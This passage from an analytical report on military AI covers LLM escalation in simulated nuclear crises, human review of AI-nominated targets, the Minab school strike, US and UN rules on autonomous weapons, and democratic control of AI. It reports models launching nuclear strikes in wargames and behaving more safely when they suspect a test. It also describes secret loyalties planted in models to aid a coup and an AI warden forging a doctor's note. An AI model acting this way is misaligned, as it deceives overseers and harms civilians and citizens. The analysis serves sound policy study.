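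The wording still had a large effect on some models. In a version where the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, the language it was already using, the rate rose to 93%. When he told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language he tried.

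Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut it by up to 48%. Because such changes can reduce escalation, they conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature.

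Their experiment shows that users have some control, but it doesn't justify that conclusion. They tested one small model, and even with the best instruction the players still escalated over the 14 days. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower escalation score might mean the advice was wiser or just more timid. And if a 50-word instruction can make a model much calmer, a different one of the same length, written by a contractor or a hurried officer, might make it much more aggressive.

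A fixed set of answer options can also distort results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. Part of the models' apparent reluctance to cooperate therefore came from the limited options.

### What the games say about real advice

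A model may act differently in a game than it would in a real crisis. Several models refused when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Some of the launches in his results might therefore have been refusals in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring, because military planners often work with hypothetical cases and exercises, and a model that sees only text may not be able to tell an exercise from a war.

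Games can also make models look safer than they are. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that three open-weight models behaved unsafely less often in trials where their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% in those trials and 39% in the others. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a crisis, so the rates in these games shouldn't be read as forecasts.

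Details that a wargame leaves out may also affect how models behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the harm it does to people. Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians. In the English version of his scenario where a launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet brought up moral considerations itself in 13 of 30 runs. It launched in one of those 13 and in 11 of the other 17. This doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint, but it is a reason to worry about a summary that leaves out the family in the gatehouse, because a second model might base its advice on that summary.

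Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The closest model matched the students on 54% of decisions in the first round, but no model matched them on more than a third in the second. A test that stops after one round could therefore make a model seem more like a human adviser than it is.

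Students in a classroom are a poor substitute for a cabinet, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same nuclear scenarios as the models. The experiments therefore can't show that models are more likely to escalate than the people they would advise. But a model's tendency to escalate, like any other flaw in it, would affect every headquarters that used the model.

The last objection is that no military is known to let a model make these decisions alone. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Even when a leader makes the final decision, a model can narrow the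 choice by leaving out an option. It is unclear how much such advice influences experienced officials, and these games couldn't be used to measure this because they included no human decision-makers.

### What a buyer should test

A department that wants to buy a model for crisis advice can measure some of this itself, as it can with refusals, by testing its own scenarios on the exact system its staff will use. It should test consistency first. Testers can write the launcher crisis in ten ways without changing the facts, run each version many times, and count how often the advice moves between waiting, threatening and attacking. They need repeated runs to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness and to find rare answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the recommendation won't appear in five runs. Testers need 29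 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A model whose advice was always "wait" would pass this test, so the testers should also change facts that ought to affect the advice. The advice should probably change if the launchers turn back from the border, but it should stay the same if the report only lists the options in a different order.

Next, the testers should check whether the model adjusts its advice to please the user. They can keep the facts the same while the commander favours a strike in one version, favours waiting in another and gives no opinion in a third. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) used a similar design in business. A model advised a vice-president who proposed either to put more money into an earlier investment or to change course. After good results, the model supported putting in more money in about 6% of cases when the vice-president proposed it,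 and in about 86% when the vice-president proposed changing course. Its advice depended heavily on the user's proposal, but it was contradicting the user, so testers looking only for flattery would have missed the effect.

The most important question is whether advisers decide better with the model than without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a design that a military could adapt. The researchers gave people a decision with real incentives and randomly assigned them to chat with an AI model, chat with another person or get no advice. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed what they did. Praise from officers who try a model is therefore weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

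The final decision in a crisis exercise has no single correct answer, but some parts of the exercise do. The opposing team can write down its real intentions before each move, so umpires can check whether the advisers read them correctly. Umpires can also plant a false report and see who notices. They can record whether a team considered options that the model had not suggested. Experts who don't know which teams used the model can then judge the decisions.

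Such a trial would need many teams. If 30% of teams without the model seriously misread the opponent, and 20% of teams with it did, the department would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 35 in each, it could detect only a much larger improvement, such as a fall from 30% to 5%. A small trial would be just as unlikely to show that a model had made its advisers moderately worse.

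## Human judgment over the use of force

If the government decides to strike the launchers, someone still has to decide whether this particular attack is lawful. A model can help with that decision, but states and individuals cannot transfer their legal responsibility to a machine, as the UN points out in Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Governments disagree about how much of the decision a person has to make.

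### What the law requires of an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. The fullest statement of its rules on attacks is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the three basic rules in outline.

The first rule, distinction, allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, so the launchers are a lawful target and the family in the gatehouse is not. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house has a military use must presume that it doesn't.

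The second is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected direct military advantage. The law has no formula for comparing civilian deaths with destroyed launchers, so a commander has to weigh them using the information available at the time.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew under fire may do less checking than staff planning a raid for next week. It is less clear whether a commander who chose to attack a thousand targets in a day can use lack of time as a justification.

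The protocol also requires states to review each new weapon and decide whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. Reviewers need to know what a weapon will do, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Each new version of a frontier model could also make the last review out of date. Software that only recommends targets may escape review altogether, since a state can argue that it isn't a weapon.

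### Three standards for human involvement

The Department of Defense issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define that phrase, and US officials have defended the wording as deliberately flexible. In their view, a captain who decides when to switch on an automatic gun, and against what kind of threat, has exercised judgment over every shot it fires. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

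Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require that the user understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, limits where and for how long the weapon operates, and can stop it. They also require that someone is accountable for the result.

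The third standard is that a person approves each strike. It is the easiest to check because a log can record who gave approval and when, though not what that person knew.

The table applies the standards to three cases. The first two columns are matters of interpretation.

| Case | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control | A person approves each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles after the captain switches it on | Yes | Probably | No |
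| An officer approves a strike on a building after 20 seconds, using only a model's summary | Unclear | No | Yes |
| An officer examines the evidence, has time to ask questions and can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Approval of each strike is therefore not necessary for serious human control, and it doesn't guarantee it either.

### The argument against autonomous frontier models

The usual argument against letting a frontier model select and attack targets by itself has three premises: a lawful attack requires someone or something to tell military targets from civilian ones reliably, present models can't do this, and people can catch the models' errors. If all three are true, an armed force that takes people out of the decision loses a safeguard it needs to stay within the law.

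Armed forces have used autonomous defences for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further orders. It cannot identify civilians and responds only to features such as speed and direction, so the captain uses it where civilian objects are unlikely to move like missiles. A person can therefore satisfy much of the law in advance by restricting where and when a weapon operates. That is much harder in a town, where telling a fighter from a civilian may depend on what someone is carrying and why.

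Even narrow systems make fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as enemy missiles, and its operators did not correct the error.

Combat speed is the best argument for autonomy. If twenty drones will reach a ship in 15 seconds, nobody can consider them one at a time, and sailors would die under a rule that required it. This argument justifies autonomous defence against drones and missiles, although a general-purpose language model seems poorly suited to that job. It does not justify autonomous attacks on buildings, because buildings don't move and a person has time to decide whether to strike them.

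The premise about present models may not stay true for long. In Li and colleagues' written scenarios, the leading commercial models already mostly stayed within the law. But choosing a lawful option from a written description is much easier than recognising a target through smoke, and no comparable public test shows a frontier model identifying real targets in combat. Showing that an error rate is very low takes tens of thousands of trials without an error, so those who want to field such a weapon should have to produce the evidence.

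If a later model passes such a test and makes fewer mistakes than trained officers, the argument from reliability would favour using the model for that task, and opponents would need other reasons. The UN human rights office worries about who would be accountable for an unlawful killing. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, however accurate they become. Proportionality would also remain a problem, since testers have no set of correct answers for how many civilian deaths are excessive.

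### Whether people catch a machine's errors

Decision support depends on the third premise. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report the best-known experiment on this in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

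Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course might therefore make some users' judgment worse by replacing slight distrust with overreliance. However, the participants were members of the public with less at stake than an officer.

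In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide in a simulation whether to fire on targets they had seen briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions well over half the time. Relying on advice is partly reasonable after such a brief look, but the robot's advice contained no information about the targets.

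Neither experiment used frontier models. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, surveyed 319 office workers about generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Because the survey relied on workers' own accounts of their habits, it can't show how many errors they missed. In the 2026 study of advice in conversations, by contrast, the AI's advice didn't change what people did.

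Together, the studies show that automation bias is real and varies greatly with the task and the user. None of them measured it in trained targeting officers using a frontier model in a war. They also focused more on bad advice than on missing warnings, though missing warnings may be the greater danger when a model summarises reports.

More accurate models could make human reviewers less vigilant. If one in ten of a model's target nominations is wrong, an officer who reviews 20 a day will encounter about two errors a day and learn to look for them. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same officer will encounter an error about every 50 days, and may have stopped looking by then. The more accurate model would still cause far fewer wrong strikes, but human review would add less protection.

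People also make serious errors without bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending toward them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

This evidence weakens the case for human approval as a safeguard, but it does little to support autonomy. If officers often miss a model's errors, a system that requires their approval is closer to an autonomous weapon than its makers claim, and both kinds of system need better evidence that their targets are correct.

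### One thousand targets in one shift

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and ten reviewers have one eight-hour shift to check them. If only one person reviews each target and nobody takes a break, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each.

The scale of the example is realistic. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The department hasn't published how many people reviewed those targets or for how long, so the example doesn't describe how that review was done.

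In those 4.8 minutes, a reviewer has to confirm that the object is what the software says it is, check how old the images are, look for signs of civilians and weigh the likely harm. The analyst at the depot had half an hour just to confirm what the object was. Giving every target half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 reviewers.

Suppose 30 of the nominations are wrong, and a half-hour review catches 24 of them while a 4.8-minute review catches 12. The shorter review would let 18 wrong targets through instead of six. These rates are invented, but an armed force could measure its own, and should do so before deciding how fast to review targets.

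Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If 900 targets are simple, such as tanks in an open desert, two minutes each would take 1,800 minutes. The other 3,000 minutes would allow half an hour for each of the 100 difficult ones. This is sensible as long as someone can tell which targets are difficult. If the software does the sorting, it will classify a school as a simple target when an old database lists the building as a barracks.

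Whether 4.8 minutes is enough for judgment depends on the target and on what the reviewer can see. It may be plenty for a launcher that has just fired, if the reviewer has live video and nobody is nearby. It is too little for a building if the reviewer has to find older images, call the analyst who wrote the report and work out who lives next door. No amount of time is enough if the reviewer sees only the model's summary or expects trouble for refusing.

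In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person marked by Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, often just to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts checked targets independently. Prompt Media notes that Lavender is a decision support system and shouldn't automatically be confused with an autonomous weapon. If the officers' account is accurate, that distinction did very little to protect the people on the list.

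A headquarters can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgment by planting false targets among the real ones, with a safeguard that prevents strikes on them. Planting twenty would add only 96 minutes of work to the shift. If reviewers rejected only five of the twenty, they would probably be missing most of the real errors too. Some of the planted targets should have an outdated record as their only fault, because those resemble the worst known error of 2026.

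### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who described them to Bloomberg, and other outlets have relayed Bloomberg's report. That report is good evidence about the chain of errors, but outsiders can't check it against the documents.

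According to these officials, the school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the compound, and satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground and sports markings. US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

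The officials also blamed the pace of the opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians. They said some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

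The UN-backed mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The United States denies it. The finding is serious but weaker than a criminal conviction, and it doesn't bind any court.

AI's role is much less certain than the database's. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets for the campaign. Available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. It also does not establish that a language model handled this target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

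Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but he has said that such use would not have breached the company's limits. Anthropic's limit on weapons concerns fully autonomous ones, so Claude could have helped select the school without violating the contract if a person approved the target.

If Cooper's general description holds for this strike, then a person approved it, as the first standard requires. But the strike seems not to have met the standard of meaningful human control, because whoever approved it apparently lacked a basic fact about the target that the government already had. The legal presumption in favour of schools may not have helped either, since it applies when there is doubt, and someone who trusted the database would have had no doubt about the target.

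Mistakes like the one at Minab also happened before anyone used such software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers picked the wrong building and databases failed to show the embassy's new location. AI may still have contributed at Minab by letting the military process more targets than its staff could verify, and by giving users the impression that something else was checking them.

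If the officials' account is right, discovering the truth about the Minab target would have taken less than 30 minutes. A reviewer might have seen the playground in one of the available satellite images. Software could also have helped by comparing each target's listed purpose with its latest images. A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. These tools may well prevent some errors, but they will also give users a better reason to assume that the system would have warned them of a problem. The department should therefore measure how many outdated records the tools miss.

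### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee accepted most of the language from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

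The text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and lists what the systems need for this:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
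- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with international law, treaties, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy

The list partly defines the old phrase in terms an inspector can check. The records would be especially useful after a strike like Minab, because investigators could see which database entry had put the school on the target list. But a system could have all six features and still send ten people 1,000 targets in a shift. The published account of the text includes no minimum time for review and no requirement to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

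The bill would also write the department's existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The rules would apply before the department prototypes, formally develops or fields AI in weapons, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The department's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. This would be a demanding job for an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds that year.

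The committee also wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose duties would include training, doctrine and putting the weapons to use. PolicyRisk reports that the head of this command would also be the main operational test authority for those systems. This would create a conflict of interest, because the commander would be judging weapons that the command exists to promote.

A central repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters. If ten reviewers on different bases each caught one school that a database listed as a barracks, their combined reports could show that what each had taken for a single bad record was part of a wider fault.

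The text bans the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The text's ban would not stop a model from recommending a launch, as models sometimes did in simulated crises, or from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the committee left that provision out.

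Judging by their titles, two other sections of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are relevant. One calls for an assessment of how AI affects the skills military personnel retain, which bears on whether they could still catch a machine's errors. The other calls for a report on how far the department has carried out its instruction on reducing civilian harm.

None of this had become law by late October. The bill stalled in the Senate in July, when Democrats blocked debate on it because of the war with Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version that month. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress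 to put limits on military AI in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The House version also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, so some form of incident reporting has a better chance of surviving than provisions that only one chamber supports.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

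Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries favoured binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, and Russian objections to procedure led the chair to cancel some formal sessions. Because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block what most others want.

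The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument.

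The compromise is progress, because the states had previously agreed only to discuss the subject and have now agreed to draft something. But any of the three opponents can still block a binding result in 2028. Some observers and former military officials think supporters should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, but the countries that make many of the weapons would probably not join the resulting treaty.

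The talks don't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, so even the protocol that campaigners asked for might not have applied to the strike on Minab.

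## What alignment with democratic values means

Almost everyone in the debate over military AI claims to want models that serve democratic values, but people mean at least four things by this, and a government can achieve any one of them without the others. Some mean that democracies should have better AI than autocracies. Others mean that governments should respect people's rights when they use AI, that elected and accountable officials should control it, or that a model's answers shouldn't favour a political side.

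### Who uses each meaning

The idea that democracies must stay ahead is common in defence policy. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* urges the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI, partly by studying how its most dangerous enemies could use the technology. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, calls for stronger export controls to protect the US lead in computing power. By this standard, a model serves democracy if it helps democratic countries stay ahead, regardless of how they use it.

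Civil-liberties groups usually take democratic values to mean individual rights, such as privacy, free speech and a fair trial. These rights also protect people from elected governments, which is why many constitutions make them hard for a majority to remove.

OpenAI also appeals to control by elected officials. Its proposal says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules for frontier AI. But this control would be weak, because the proposed federal body for testing the most capable models could not block a release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, that companies could also release their models if the tests ran late. She adds that lawmakers who merely ratified companies' proposals would not be honouring the spirit of a democratic process.

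The Trump administration has made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to the government.

Staying ahead of rival states can conflict with protecting citizens' privacy. An intelligence agency could probably improve its models by training them on citizens' tax and medical records. If a rival state already did this, copying it could help the agency stay ahead but would violate citizens' right to privacy.

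Control by elected, accountable officials can also conflict with rights. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people of Japanese descent from the US West Coast, and Congress made it a crime to disobey. The army sent about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens, to camps. The Census Bureau helped by showing the army where they lived. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944.

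Neutrality can also conflict with elected control. Suppose a president announces that a neighbouring country is building a nuclear weapon, but the intelligence reports don't support the claim. A truthful, nonpartisan model would have to tell analysts that the evidence is weak, and the president might prefer a model that didn't.

### The "woke AI" order

Trump signed the order on neutrality in July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological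 neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order responds to real failures. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. The paper also cites research showing that the political views models express are usually closest to the centre left.

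But the order isn't neutral itself, because the only ideology it names as a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order, repeats the principle without that example.

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research and advocacy group, objects that agencies will decide what counts as truth and neutrality, and predicts that the order will promote censorship. Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. Both could be right, because even if officials rarely check, a supplier that might lose a contract and have to pay to remove its model has a reason to make the model cautious about criticising the administration.

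The guidance encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems where practicable, but doesn't require them to. The Department of Energy (2026) has made neutrality rules mandatory across the department, which by default includes the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

It suggests that agencies may ask suppliers for the results of bias tests that use paired prompts on political topics, and such tests would be useful in intelligence work. An intelligence agency could give a model two reports on a protest group that differ only in the group's cause, gun rights in one and climate policy in the other, and see whether the model's estimate of the risk of violence changes. If it does, the model is unfair to one group and probably wrong about at least one of them.

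### Whether lawfulness is enough

One way to settle these conflicts is to have the model do whatever the law permits. Elected representatives make the law, voters can replace them, and courts settle disputes about what it means. On this view, a model that follows the law serves the public's will, and a company that adds its own limits overrules those representatives.

O'Keefe and his co-authors, who are legal scholars, give good reasons to take this seriously. They write that in a republic, the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People broadly agree on where to find the law, and there is an established way to resolve disagreements about it, which ethics lacks. But they use these points to argue that a model should refuse what the law forbids. It doesn't follow that a model should do everything the law allows, and they accept that the law may not always be a sufficient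 limit.

A government's own lawyers often decide what the law permits it to do. The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, though in practice the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel mostly exercises this power. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some of the questions the office answers are unlikely to reach a court.

In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. Congress had made torture a crime eight years earlier. The memo leaked in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks. For almost two years, a model that relied on the government's account of the law would have helped plan interrogations using the memo's definition of torture.

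Voters can't correct a legal interpretation they don't know exists. Governments have good reasons to keep operations secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how they interpret the law. The argument from lawfulness therefore works only if "lawful" refers to law that the public can read.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that do little harm when a person takes them but a great deal when AI takes them at greater speed or scale. Suppose the law lets inspectors examine anyone's licences, permits and tax returns, and each examination takes a day. Checking 5,000 people who signed a petition against the government would take one inspector about 20 years, so legislators never needed to forbid it. A model might check them all overnight and find a minor violation, such as a late form or an unlicensed shed, in most of the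 files.

Every fine that followed would be lawful, but no representative voted for this use of the power. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, raise a similar concern about privacy law, where automated monitoring could make enforcement more aggressive than legislators intended.

Lawfulness also depends on what happens when officials break the law. Victims can sometimes sue, and prosecutors can bring charges, but the workshop report lists many obstacles, including legal immunity, pardons and the government's far greater resources.

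AI agents could also make it harder to sue over abuses by government. *Law-Following AI* describes a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for an insult by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. This permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, and in some states they couldn't sue the state either. The staff who withheld the medicine would have a defence because the agent had deceived them. A court might find a way to hold the official who installed the agent responsible, but the prisoner would have a harder case than against a human warden.

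Finally, a lawful act can still be illegitimate. All three branches of government approved the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, and Congress apologised for it in 1988. A use of power is legitimate only if officials gained the power fairly, still answer to voters and courts, and respect the basic rights of people who lose elections. These standards are vaguer than a statute, which is a reason to rely on the law where it is clear. They matter most where the law is secret, outdated or unjust.

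### The argument from lost refusers

Officials who want to abuse their power usually need other people's help. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the US tax service a list of political opponents to investigate. He locked it in a safe instead. In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them held back, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to the reluctance of soldiers and police to carry out their orders.

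Obedient AI could make such people unnecessary. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue this in a 2025 report, which Davidson discusses in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). They describe several routes to a coup. A country's leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, a kind of backdoor, and wait until the armed forces depended on them. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion until it was strong enough to take control.

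Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 50 go along with it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If models that always obey replace 45 of them, the plotters need only five people, and the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Real people's decisions aren't independent, since one refusal can encourage others. Copies of one model are even less independent. All 45 would probably respond to the same order in the same way, so whoever trains the model largely decides in advance whether any of them will refuse.

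The coup report recommends that AI companies set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse and check their models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's staff could corrupt all of those systems.

Some of its scenarios are still remote because they assume AI that is better than people at most of the relevant work, and in some cases robots that can replace soldiers. The models on GenAI.mil mostly assist staff who can still refuse to take part. But an abuse of power can begin with office work that a model can already do, such as compiling a list of opponents.

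A more serious objection is that staff have not reliably refused to take part in abuses. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups, many of which were acting lawfully. It ended only after activists burgled an FBI office and sent the files to newspapers. If staff often go along with abuses, replacing them with obedient models would remove less protection than the argument implies.

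Refusers can also undermine democracy. In 2020 James Jeffrey, the US envoy for Syria, said his team had hidden from senior leaders how many American troops remained there after President Trump ordered a withdrawal. Voters had elected Trump to make that decision, whether or not the withdrawal was wise.

Commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, debated whether a human takeover would at least make an AI takeover less likely. One argued that it would mainly reduce the chance of avoiding both, because plotters would have to trust AI with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

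AI could also weaken these checks without a coup. Jack Goldsmith, who withdrew the 2002 interrogation memo when he ran the Office of Legal Counsel, and fellow law professor Alan Rozenshtein have discussed how AI could centralise power across government agencies and reduce the role of human deliberation. An agency decision that once required ten people to agree might need only one person and a model.

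### What a model should do with an unlawful order

If an official orders an AI agent to forge evidence against a journalist, the agent could obey, refuse, or report the order to someone authorized to investigate it.

An obedient model is predictable and leaves responsibility with the official, but the results then depend entirely on the official's honesty. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". Its only reason to follow the law is to keep its boss out of trouble, so it will break the law whenever it expects the boss to get away with it.

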